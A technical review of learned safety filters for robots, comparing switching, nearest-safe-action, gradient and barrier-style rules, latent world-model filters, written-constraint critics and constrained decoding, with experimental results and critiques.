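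The unfiltered return is an unfair target because the shortest route to the goal ran through the disc. Two methods that built safety into the policy's training also reached 100% safety, with lower returns of 2.8 and −2.1. However, the researchers do not report how often the filtered car reached its goal, and the return alone does not show it. The filter also worked with policies that had not trained alongside it. It kept the car safe in every episode even when the policy steered at random, and the lowest safety rate with any policy was 98.8%.

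The hardware test used a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats one of four metal coils inside it. The filter had to keep the limb within 30 degrees of its resting position while a fixed sequence of commands drove it along a diamond-shaped path. The researchers trained the critic in a simulator fitted to recorded movements, and the simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted angle. The limb stayed within its limits, but only after the researchers raised ε to 90, which made the filter very conservative. Each safe step adds at most 1 point, so an action can score 90 only if at least 90 safe steps follow.

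These systems are small. The car's state is a position and a heading, and the limb's state is two angles and their speeds. The limb also has only four possible actions, so the filter can find the safest one by comparing four numbers. An arm with continuous joint commands has to rely on an actor network to find the safest action, and that network can be wrong too.

### Jerky switching and deadlock

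The switching rule executes the nominal action in full when the score is just above the threshold and the fallback in full when it is just below. If the policy keeps steering toward an obstacle, the fallback pushes the robot back, the score rises, and the next proposed action passes the filter and brings the robot back to the threshold. This cycle can repeat several times a second, and each switch abruptly changes the motor commands.

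In a deadlock, the policy keeps proposing the same unsafe action and the fallback keeps undoing it, so the robot stays safe but never finishes its task. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can cause deadlocks when safety and the task conflict strongly, because it was trained without regard to the task.

Nakamura and colleagues observed the same problem on a real Franka arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The nominal policy had learned from demonstrations of good and bad grasps. In 60 trials from three starting positions, the unfiltered arm lifted the bag safely in 38% and spilled the sweets in 62%. With the switching rule, it never spilled the sweets, but its success rate was still 38%, because in the other 62% of trials it stalled without lifting the bag.

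Adjusting the threshold doesn't necessarily help. In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (2026), Chen and Nan tested Recovery RL's switching rule on a simulated arm that had to carry an object over a wall. With a risk threshold of 0.5, the arm collided with the wall in 6% of episodes but never completed the task. The best alternative they found, 0.8, raised the success rate to 92%, but the arm then collided in 97% of episodes, slightly more than with no filter.

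### Choose the nearest safe action

Often only part of an action is dangerous. If an arm is moving forward and down towards a table, the filter could remove the downward part and keep the rest. The second rule therefore looks for the smallest change that makes the action safe:

u = the action closest to u_nom among all actions with Q(x, u) ≥ ε

Classical barrier-function filters can often solve this problem exactly and quickly because they model the robot's motion as a simple function of the action. A neural Q-function lacks this simple structure, so the filter has to search through candidate actions. Nakamura and colleagues generate 7,600 candidates for their arm, mostly by blending the nominal action with the fallback in different proportions and along different directions of movement. Scoring them all and choosing the nearest acceptable one takes about 10 milliseconds. This speed depends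 on the Q-function. When they used a world model to predict each candidate's next state instead, 10 candidates took 41 milliseconds and 50 used up the graphics card's memory.

The rule also depends on how the designer measures the distance between actions. An action for this arm combines movement, rotation and a command to open or close the gripper, and there is no obvious way to weigh a centimetre of movement against a degree of rotation or an open gripper. Corrections can also be jerky, even though each is as small as possible. If an obstacle is straight ahead, the nearest safe action may be to steer left in one cycle and right in the next. And because the rule makes the smallest sufficient change, the chosen action usually scores barely above ε, so a small error in the critic's score can let an unsafe action through.

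Chen and Nan combine small corrections with an emergency takeover. In each cycle, their filter goes through these steps:

1. If the proposed action does not move the robot towards the nearest obstacle, execute it.
2. If the robot is very close to the obstacle and the estimated collision risk is high, let a recovery policy take over.
3. If the risk is moderate, search near the proposed action for one with a lower risk, and execute it if it lowers the risk by a set amount.
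4. Otherwise, execute the proposed action.

On the wall task, the arm collided in 13% of 150 episodes, compared with 94% without a filter, and the success rate rose from 90% to 95%. Every episode that succeeded without the filter also succeeded with it. Without the small corrections in step 3, the success rate was the same, but the number of collision-free episodes fell from 130 to 108. All results are from simulation, with one training run per method, so that drop could partly be due to chance.

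The first step can itself cause a deadlock. An arm pressing against a wall has no measurable speed towards it, so a check based on measured motion would let it keep pushing. For this task, the researchers computed the direction from the commanded action instead.

### Climb the gradient of the score

Instead of scoring thousands of candidates, a filter can start from the proposed action and improve it step by step. The gradient of Q with respect to the action gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. The filter moves the action a short distance η in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the score passes:

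u ← u + η · ∇Q(x, u) / |∇Q(x, u)|

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this rule to correct manipulation policies learned by imitation. The step size η is 0.05, and the search stops after at most ten steps, so the final action can differ from the proposed one by at most 0.5. The search takes 2.3 steps on average.

Their critic has a different notion of failure from the ones described so far. It combines three measures:

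- Visibility is high when the object is near the centre of the camera image.
- Recognisability is high when the image resembles those in the demonstrations.
- Graspability is high when the gripper is close to a good grasp.

A small network weights the measures by task phase, because the gripper inevitably blocks the view as it closes on the object. With fixed equal weights, the combined measure classified none of 152 successful runs as safe. The Q-function estimates the lowest value the combined measure will reach if the nominal policy continues. A negative score therefore means the policy will probably fail at its task, whether or not anything gets damaged.

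To collect failures without risking the robot, the researchers built a digital twin of the scene using Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs. This took 100 images and about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy in the twin about 500 times per task while moving and turning objects and adding noise to the actions. About 40% of these runs failed.

Gradient ascent stops working where the score is flat, even if the critic separates safe from unsafe actions almost perfectly. Ahmed and Begum trained a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier for comparison, and it scored 0.987 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its gradient was close to zero for 97.4% of unsafe state-action pairs, and gradient ascent on it found a safe action in only 6.9% of cases. The researchers used their own reference Q-function to judge which actions were safe, which may favour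 their method.

Training shapes the critic's score to peak at the demonstrated action and fall off with distance from it, which avoids flat regions. It also limits how steeply the score can change, so that the gradient doesn't swing wildly between neighbouring actions. In a test starting from 200 unsafe states, gradient ascent succeeded in 20% of cases with neither measure, 35% with the limit alone and 100% with both.

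A real Franka arm then had to pick up a particular sweet or move an object into a bowl, after the researchers shifted the objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees. Without the filter, the arm succeeded in 25% of runs on the first task and 20% on the second. With the filter, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task, and the filter intervened less than once per run on average.

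These results are striking, but some of the figures are inconsistent. A success rate of 25% in 50 runs would mean 12.5 successes, and the paper gives the warning time before a failure as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another, which is shorter than one control cycle of the arm. The critic's predictions also become unreliable when objects are displaced further than they were in the twin. Because the twin does not simulate contact forces, it predicted success for some grasps that failed on the real robot.

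Even with a well-shaped score, the search only finds improvements near its starting point. If the proposed action leads straight at an obstacle and steering left or right is equally good, the gradient in the steering direction can be zero even though the robot needs to turn. The search can also climb towards an action that the critic overrates, because an error in the critic can raise the score just as a real improvement does.

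### Limit how fast the score may fall

The first three rules do nothing until the proposed action falls below the threshold. A control barrier function acts earlier by limiting how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. Nakamura and colleagues apply this idea to a learned Q-function. Their filter chooses the action nearest to the proposed one among those that satisfy

Q(x, u) − ε ≥ α · (V(x) − ε)

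Here V(x) is the highest score available in the current state, and 0 ≤ α < 1. With α = 0.9, a single action may reduce the margin above ε by at most a tenth. With α = 0, the condition becomes Q(x, u) ≥ ε, which is the nearest-safe-action rule.

The cart from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose it is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, and the policy always proposes holding its speed. With exact undiscounted scores and ε = 0, the two rules produce these movements:

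| Time | Switching rule | Barrier-style limit, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m away, 2 m/s | 4 m away, 2 m/s |
| 2 s | 2 m away, 2 m/s | 3 m away, 1 m/s |
| 3 s | 1 m away, 1 m/s | 2 m away, 1 m/s |
| 4 s | 1 m away, stopped | 2 m away, stopped |

At 4 metres, the best available score is 2.5, so the limit requires a score of at least 1.25. Holding speed scores only 0.5, so the cart brakes. The switching rule allows holding speed because 0.5 is above zero, but the cart then has to brake twice in a row at the last moment.

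The limit can also block the task. If the cart has to stop 1 metre from the wall, it will never get there with α = 0.5. At 2 metres, the limit requires a score of 0.75, but moving forward at the lowest available speed scores 0.5. Lowering α to 0.3 would allow the move.

This rule needs a score that falls gradually as danger approaches. Many camera-based critics are trained on labels that mark each image only as safe or failed. Nakamura and colleagues show that such a critic's score stays near its maximum until shortly before a failure, then drops sharply. Before the drop, nearly every action satisfies the limit, whatever the value of α. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used the same labels to train a failure function that changes smoothly between safe and failed examples. They also took half of the critic's training data from the nominal policy, because a critic trained only on the fallback's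 cautious actions scores task actions inaccurately.

In a simulated test with a steering car, researchers measured how far the filter moved the action when it intervened. Steering commands ranged from −2 to 2. With the smooth critic, the average change was 2.0 under the switching rule and 1.1 under the barrier-style limit, and the car avoided every collision under both. With the ordinary critic, the limit reduced the average change only from 1.5 to 1.3. Part of the 45% reduction with the smooth critic, which the researchers emphasise, comes from that critic's larger changes under the switching rule. Under the barrier-style limit, the difference between the two critics is modest.

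The gain was much clearer on the arm with the bag of sweets. With the smooth critic and the barrier-style limit, the arm again spilled nothing, and its success rate rose from 38% to 80%. With the ordinary critic, the success rate stayed at 38%. In a separate test with a fixed command to lift the bag diagonally, the filter removed the unsafe upward movement and let the arm slide the bag along the table. The switching rule had allowed little movement in either direction.

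With the filter, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials from the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. From the position where the policy alternated between good and bad grasps, the arm stalled in 60% of trials. The researchers attribute the stalls to the filter sometimes pushing the arm into situations that the policy's demonstrations did not cover, which left the policy unable to continue. A smoother filter doesn't solve this problem, because the policy still has to finish the task from wherever the corrections leave the robot.

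### When no action passes

Every rule must specify what the filter does when no action is acceptable. With an exact critic, this happens under the barrier-style limit exactly when V(x) is below ε, because the limit is then higher than any action's score. Otherwise, the safest action always satisfies the limit. A filter that searches among samples can also miss acceptable actions that exist, so it makes sense to include the fallback among the samples.

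The filter by Nakamura and colleagues executes the fallback in this case. The switching rule similarly executes the highest-scoring action, even if that score is negative. The filter by Chen and Nan executes the proposed action if it finds no correction that lowers the risk enough, unless the robot is close enough to the obstacle for the recovery policy to take over. This preserves progress when the critic has raised a false alarm, but it means the robot carries out an action that its filter has flagged. For gradient ascent, Ahmed and Begum specify when the search stops but not what the robot should do if the search has found nothing by then.

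The highest-scoring action can be a poor last resort. When the cart is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, braking, holding speed and speeding up all score −0.5, because each ends at the wall. But braking would halve the impact speed compared with holding speed. A worst-margin critic gives these outcomes the same score if its failure function measures only distance, so a fixed rule to brake would work better here.

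A similar tie can trap a robot that is in no danger. With ε at 1.5, as in the previous section, the filter rejects every action of a cart parked 1 metre from the wall, even backing away. Staying put and backing away tie for the highest score, 0.5, so a filter that picks the highest-scoring action may leave the cart where it is. The designer has to break the tie, for example with a fallback that moves the robot away from the nearest obstacle.

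## Safety filters that work from camera images and written constraints

The braking car's filter was given the car's speed and its distance to the wall. A robot that relies on cameras starts with images instead, and even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, none of which is a distance or a speed. The image may also not show everything that matters. When an arm lifts an open bag of sweets, the bag hides most of them, and it would be very hard to write a formula for when they start to slide out. A filter for such tasks has to learn what the state is, what a failure looks like and how the scene responds to actions.

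### Learning from imagined failures

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter, which they call a latent safety filter. It has four learned parts:

1. The encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
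3. The failure classifier scores a latent state as positive if the scene looks safe and negative if a failure is visible. It learns from labelled images and takes the place of the failure function h.
4. The critic learns the worst classifier score the robot will reach, using the discounted worst-margin target.

To train the critic, the program encodes a recorded image, uses the world model to predict where a series of actions would lead, and updates the critic on those predictions. The recordings must include some failures, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. But the robot doesn't have to fail again while the critic learns.

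At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to, and the critic scores that state. The filter applies the switching rule to this score, which serves the same purpose as Q(x, u). The fallback is a safety policy trained alongside the critic.

The researchers tested how much a filter loses by working from images, using a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a disc. A critic that received images and the car's heading correctly classified 97.6% of states as safe or unsafe, compared with 98.0% for a critic that received the exact position. From 250 starting states in which a perfect controller could avoid the disc, the image-based safety policy avoided it 240 times and the position-based policy 246 times.

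In a harder simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so distance alone could not define failure. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but the critic had already given a negative score at step 14, when they were only starting to tip. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL's failure-probability critic, trained on the same world model. Each row covers 50 runs:

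| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had only four fewer failures than SQRL at the looser threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. It is much clearer that SQRL is sensitive to its threshold, since halving the threshold left the arm idle in most runs.

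The researchers then tested a real Franka arm with an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 attempts: 1,000 random movements, 150 clean lifts and 150 spills. One nominal policy had learned a bad grasp from demonstrations with a sealed bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills lost a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. These figures don't measure how often the arm completed the lift. In the later experiment with barrier-style limits, the switching rule prevented spills but often stalled the arm.

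The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, when the researchers replayed a recorded movement that would have caused a spill. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags similarly to the old ones, but that the world model had not been trained on how the new ones move.

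### When the world model imagines a way out

A world model makes a prediction for any action, even an unfamiliar one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why this is dangerous, using a simulated car that has to avoid two areas. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of them. When the world model had to predict the result of entering that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the area as safe.

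Because the critic's target takes a maximum, it favours such overrated actions, as it did for the cart, and the safety policy learns to use them in an emergency.

Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues excluded right turns from their car's training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision, because its critic relied on a world model that had not learned right turns.

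Seo and colleagues treat a highly uncertain prediction as a failure. They train several extra networks, five for robot arms and ten for the car, to predict the next latent state. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree about transitions unlike those in the data. Some outcomes are unpredictable even with plenty of data, though, and the filter should not mistake this randomness for ignorance. Each network therefore predicts a probability distribution, and the uncertainty u is

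u = entropy of the combined predictions − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero. If each confidently predicts a different outcome, u is large. The failure function becomes

h(z, u) = min{ classifier score of z, κ · (u_max − u) }

Here u_max is the highest uncertainty the filter allows, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds u_max, h is negative even if the imagined scene looks safe. The critic trains on this function as before, so it also learns to rate as unsafe any state from which every escape is dangerous or unfamiliar.

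The researchers set u_max using recordings kept out of training, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar transitions. In a car test without any recorded failures, the critic detected 95% of unsafe states. Raising u_max by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. A critic that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar detected 56%, because the world model's false predictions look familiar too.

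The main simulated test required an arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With uncertainty u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
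| With a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding u reduced failures by a third, but the filter intervened five times as often. The measure that did not separate ignorance from randomness prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. Conservative Q-learning, which inspired the conservative safety critic, was less effective here, with failures in 33% of attempts.

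Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the ordinary latent filter. The method still cannot catch every error, because the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

### Showing the filter what to avoid

Each of these filters learns one definition of failure, and changing it requires new labels and more training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint at run time with an image of the situation to avoid.

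The encoder converts this image into a latent state z_c, and the failure function measures how much the current scene resembles it:

h(z; z_c) = −similarity(z, z_c)

The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a scene counts as a failure when its similarity exceeds a set threshold. The critic receives z_c as an extra input. During training, the program picks a random recorded image as the constraint each time, so the critic learns to predict how closely the scene will come to resemble any such image even if the robot does its best to prevent this.

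Two images can resemble each other in ways unrelated to safety, so the researchers train another network, the projector, to extract the relevant features. For a simulated car, they trained it on pairs of images labelled with the distance between the car's positions. The critic misclassified 48% of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8% with it.

Across 50 constraint images, the safety policy kept the car safe from 92% of the starting states where this was possible. A latent filter trained for one fixed area reached 91% on that area, so handling different constraints did not noticeably reduce safety in this test.

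The user can also adjust how much distance the robot keeps by labelling pairs of images as too similar or not, without retraining the critic. When the researchers set the forbidden radius to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, but the car still entered the forbidden area from 8 to 12% of the starting states.

The researchers tested the filter on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, replaying 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions. The chocolates came closer than permitted less than 2% of the time. The researchers had also trained separate fixed filters for particular regions. The filter recognised a forbidden region that lay between two of these regions, but none of the fixed filters detected it.

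The method is less general than its name suggests. Both experiments used constraints on where something may be, and the projectors were trained on position labels. A constraint such as "don't tear the bag" would need a projector trained to recognise tears. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the world model saw the constraint image in training.

### Putting the constraint into words

A written constraint is easier to provide than an image, but adding it to a robot policy's instructions may have no effect. In one example, Tabbara and colleagues told π0.5, a VLA from the same family as π0, not to hit or grasp any object, but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They therefore trained a separate safety critic that takes the constraint as an input.

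The filter uses the vision-language part of π0.5 as its encoder. The encoder processes two camera views, the written constraint and the arm's position together, and produces 968 vectors, which the filter averages into one vector of 2,048 numbers. Because the constraint is part of the input, the critic can score the same action differently depending on what the user has asked the robot to avoid.

The researchers tested the filter in three simulated tasks:

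- In Safe Grab, the arm carries a block to a goal while avoiding one or two named objects out of a milk box, a wine bottle and a book.
- In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table while avoiding the same kinds of object.
- In Stack Blocks, it stacks three or four coloured blocks in a given order, and the constraint names the next block to grasp.

The nominal controllers are hand-written programs that ignore the constraint. To separate errors of vision from other errors, the researchers also trained critics on the exact positions of all objects. And they compared one shared critic per task with specialised critics that each handle a single object. The results for the two collision tasks cover 50 scenes each:

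| Critic | Grab: success | Grab: collisions | Grab: interventions | Wipe: dirt removed | Wipe: collisions | Wipe: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 76% | – | 62% | 84% | – |
| Positions, specialised | 62% | 48% | 18% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Positions, shared | 60% | 46% | 9% | 9% | 48% | 19% |
| Images, specialised | 54% | 56% | 19% | 6% | 58% | 18% |
| Images, shared | 40% | 46% | 18% | 6% | 72% | 13% |

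In Safe Grab, the shared image-based critic reduced collisions from 76% to 46%, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In Safe Wipe, it reduced collisions only slightly, to 72% of episodes, and the arm removed hardly any dirt.

The high collision rate in Safe Grab doesn't depend on how the filter chooses a substitute action. The results above come from choosing the nearest safe action among sampled candidates. When the researchers instead executed the safety policy's action directly, the arm still collided in 44% of episodes, and the filter again intervened at 18% of steps. An 18% intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that the filter prevents collisions.

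Tabbara and colleagues suggest that averaging the encoder's vectors may discard spatial detail. This can't fully explain the collisions in Safe Grab, because the shared critic with exact positions had the same collision rate. Videos of the failures suggest other causes. When two obstacles were close together, the arm sometimes avoided one and hit the other. It also tended to jitter in front of an obstacle without making progress, a deadlock also seen with simpler filters. The image-based critic also had only a single view without depth, which cannot show whether the arm is touching an object or only overlaps with it in the image.

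The comparison between shared and specialised critics is mixed. In Safe Grab with images, the shared critic had five fewer collisions in 50 episodes than the specialised critics, but seven fewer successes. In Safe Wipe with exact positions, the specialised critics were clearly better, with collisions in 18% of episodes, compared with 48% for the shared critic.

The shared critic did better in Stack Blocks. Working from images, it kept to the right order in 80% of three-block episodes and 64% of four-block episodes, compared with 74% and 50% for the specialised critics. With three blocks, it completed the stack in 52% of episodes and intervened at 32% of steps. With four, it completed the stack in 0% of episodes and intervened at 69% of steps. The filter does much of the task because the nominal controller always reaches for the wrong block first, and the filter has to guide it to the right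 one.

Speed is another obstacle to using this filter on a real robot. The arm receives 20 commands a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. Encoding the images and text takes 42 milliseconds, and the critic and safety policy together take less than one. But sampling and scoring 200 candidate actions raises the total to about 220 milliseconds. The simulator paused until the filter finished, which a real arm could not do. Executing the safety policy's action directly takes 43 milliseconds, which is within the 50-millisecond limit.

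### Which constraints transferred

A filter that avoids every object could appear to obey a written constraint. To rule this out, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one as an obstacle. They then steered the arm towards each object in separate runs. A filter that follows the constraint should prevent contact with the named object and allow contact with the other. The researchers repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the critic's training:

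| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Grab, familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Grab, new | 52% | 60% |
| Wipe, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wipe, new | 56% | 70% |

With familiar objects in Safe Grab, the columns differ by 48 percentage points, so the written constraint clearly affected the arm's behaviour. With new objects, the difference shrinks to 8 points, so the filter hardly distinguished the forbidden object from the permitted one. In Safe Wipe, the difference was already small with familiar objects, at 18 points, and fell to 14 with new ones, while contact with both objects became more common.

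The filter transferred better to new colours. In three-block stacking with two unfamiliar colours, the order was right in 82% of episodes, about the same as before. With four blocks, the figure fell from 64% to 44%. When the researchers replaced the two movable cubes in the three-block task with cylinders in new colours, the order was right in 72% of episodes. When they used a cube and a cylinder of the same colour, so that only the shape identified the target, the order was right in 62%.

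The researchers conclude that the filter uses both colour and shape, but the three-block results are weak evidence for this. Only two blocks can move, so choosing between them at random would give the right order about half the time. The nearer block is also always the wrong one at the start, so a filter could succeed by steering the arm to the farther block without using the constraint. A test in which the nearer block is sometimes correct would rule out this shortcut.

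None of these tests covered a new type of constraint. The researchers trained separate critics for the three tasks, and the written constraints used fixed templates, such as "avoid the" plus an object's name. The results support some transfer to new colours but little to new obstacles. They do not show that a critic trained to avoid objects could enforce an instruction to keep a cup upright.

### Vision-language models as failure detectors

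Even the image-based critics needed exact object positions during training, because the simulator used them to compute h. These positions aren't available in real kitchens. A vision-language model that could recognise violations in images would provide the missing labels.

Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a violation. Each model received two camera views of the scene and a written constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle". The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 76% of the images correctly. It recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the violations. GPT-5.5 recognised 91% of the safe images and 53% of the violations. Four of the open models detected fewer than 2% of the violations because they classified almost every image as safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86% of the violations but wrongly flagged 64% of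 the safe images.

Missed failures are especially harmful in training. If a model labels a collision as safe, h is positive at the crash, so the critic has no negative value to propagate back to the actions that caused it.

Short clips did not help the models. About 68% of the ten-frame clips contained a violation, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have been more accurate than the best model, which was right 55% of the time. Part of the difficulty is basic perception. When the researchers asked which object was closest to the gripper, Gemini answered correctly in 73% of cases, and no other model exceeded 53%.

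## Constrained decoding of a robot's movement commands

All the filters described so far correct an action after the policy chooses it. If the policy is a large model that picks each movement from a list, constrained decoding lets the filter change the probability of each movement before the model picks one. The technique comes from language models.

### Masking in language models

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

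p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To forbid the first token, the decoder sets its logit to minus infinity, which makes the logit's exponential zero. The other two probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.27, in the same ratio as before.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a way to determine which tokens to forbid. A parser reads the text generated so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next, and the decoder forbids the rest. This needs no retraining and works with any model that generates text token by token, as long as the developer can access the model's probabilities.

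### Why robots need a prediction

A parser can check whether output follows a grammar from the text alone, because a grammar restricts tokens. A robot's safety rules restrict states, such as where the robot is and what it is carrying, but the model outputs only actions. The blog post *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* gives the example of a robot that must not enter the bedroom while carrying food. Whether an action is safe depends on the robot's state, so "move ahead" is harmless in the middle of a room but dangerous at the top of a staircase. The filter therefore has to determine where each action leads before masking any, either by simulating the action or by scoring it with a safety Q-function.

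The difficulty of filtering commands during decoding depends on what one token stands for. Some navigation models choose from a short list of complete movements, such as 0.2 metres forward or a 30-degree turn, so the filter needs only a few simulations. A model that encodes an arm movement as seven tokens with 256 possible values each has about 72 quadrillion possible movements. When the model picks the first token, the filter would have to determine whether at least one choice of the other six makes the movement safe.

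### How SafeDec works

Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, apply masking to navigation models that choose complete movements. They write the safety rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about how measured quantities may change over time. They tested four rules:

- Avoidance: the robot never enters a forbidden region.
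- Geofencing: the robot always stays within the permitted regions.
- Ordering: the robot may not enter region 2 until it has visited region 1.
- No return: once the robot has left a certain region, it may not go back.

STL also defines a robustness score, which is positive if a path satisfies the rule and negative if the path breaks it. For "always" rules, the score is the lowest value along the path. For example, if an avoidance rule measures the distance to the nearest forbidden region, its score is the robot's closest approach to one. This resembles the worst margin that a safety Q-function learns, but SafeDec's score covers only the path so far and one predicted step, so it does not show whether the robot could stay safe afterwards.

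To predict that step, the filter uses a unicycle model, which treats the robot as a point that moves along its heading and can turn on the spot. In each cycle, it predicts the next position for every action and computes the robustness r of the path up to that position. Checking a rule takes about 10 microseconds per time step. The filter then changes the logits in one of two ways:

- Hard masking sets zᵢ to minus infinity if action i would break the rule.
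- Reweighting replaces zᵢ with zᵢ + β · exp(α · rᵢ), so that actions with higher robustness become more likely.

Here α and β are settings that control how strongly the rule affects the choice. Suppose a robot is 0.1 metres from a forbidden region and can either move 0.2 metres forward, into the region, or turn on the spot. The logits are 2 for moving forward and 1 for turning, so the unfiltered model moves forward 73% of the time. The robustness is −0.1 for moving forward and 0.1 for turning. With α = 1, reweighting lowers the probability of moving forward to 69% if β is 1 and to 27% if β is 10. Hard masking lowers it to zero.

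Reweighting therefore sometimes lets the robot break the rule. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because the prediction can be wrong, and masking would rule out an action that appears slightly unsafe but may be fine in reality.

The reweighting formula has two drawbacks. First, the exponential grows faster at higher robustness. With α = 1, moving 0.2 metres closer to a forbidden region lowers exp(α · r) by 0.2 at the boundary but by 3.6 when the robot is 3 metres away. The formula therefore discourages approach most where the danger is least, although a small α makes the effect nearly the same at every distance. Second, the robustness of an "always" rule can't recover after a violation, because it is the minimum over the whole path. If the robot has entered a forbidden region, leaving it scores no better than standing still.

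### What the experiments found

The researchers tested three navigation models in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, PoliFormer learned mainly by reinforcement learning, and FLaRe was pre-trained and then trained further by reinforcement learning. The models had to follow instructions such as "find a mug", and the rules referred to regions that the researchers placed at random. Each result covers 200 episodes.

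The comparison included a Simplex-style filter, which replaces an action that would break the rule with a default action such as turning on the spot. The results for PoliFormer show the percentage of episodes that satisfied the rule, followed by the task success rate:

| Method | Avoidance | Geofencing | Ordering | No return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 77.0 / 82.5 | 73.0 / 81.5 | 71.0 / 81.5 | 82.0 / 79.0 |
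| Simplex-style filter | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 66.5 |
| Hard masking | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 69.5 |
| Reweighting | 87.5 / 83.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 | 95.0 / 78.0 | 94.0 / 74.0 |

Hard masking satisfied the avoidance rule in every episode and succeeded three percentage points more often than the Simplex-style filter. That difference is only six episodes and could by itself be chance, but masking had the higher success rate in all twelve combinations of model and rule, by 0.5 to 5 points, so the advantage is probably real.

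This advantage comes from the substitute action. Masking lets the model pick another action that fits its task, while the Simplex-style filter makes the robot turn on the spot. Acting before the model chooses is not itself an advantage, because masking the actions that break the rule and then sampling gives exactly the same probabilities as sampling first and redrawing whenever the action breaks the rule.

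It is harder to say whether reweighting is better than masking. For the avoidance rule, reweighting raised PoliFormer's success rate from 78.5% to 83.5%, but some of those successes may have broken the rule. The reported success and compliance rates imply that between 71.0% and 83.5% of episodes were both successful and compliant, compared with exactly 78.5% for masking. Reweighting also works less well for some models. With FLaRe, it raised compliance with the avoidance rule only from 75.5% to 83.0%.

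The best setting of β also depended on the model. For PoliFormer, compliance and success both improved as β rose to 10, but success fell beyond that. For FLaRe, every increase in β improved compliance and lowered success.

### Adding a mask to a model trained for safety

Developers can also train a model to act safely. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with constrained reinforcement learning, which rewards task success while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training typically makes safety a soft objective, with nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot is running.

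Kapoor and colleagues added their filter to the SafeVLA model and tested it on rules about fragile and dangerous objects. A lower cost means fewer violations:

| Model | Safety cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.205 | 86.5% |
| SafeVLA with hard masking | 0.015 | 82.0% |
| SafeVLA with reweighting | 0.060 | 86.0% |
| FLaRe | 0.192 | 82.0% |
| FLaRe with hard masking | 0.115 | 84.0% |
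| FLaRe with reweighting | 0.155 | 79.0% |

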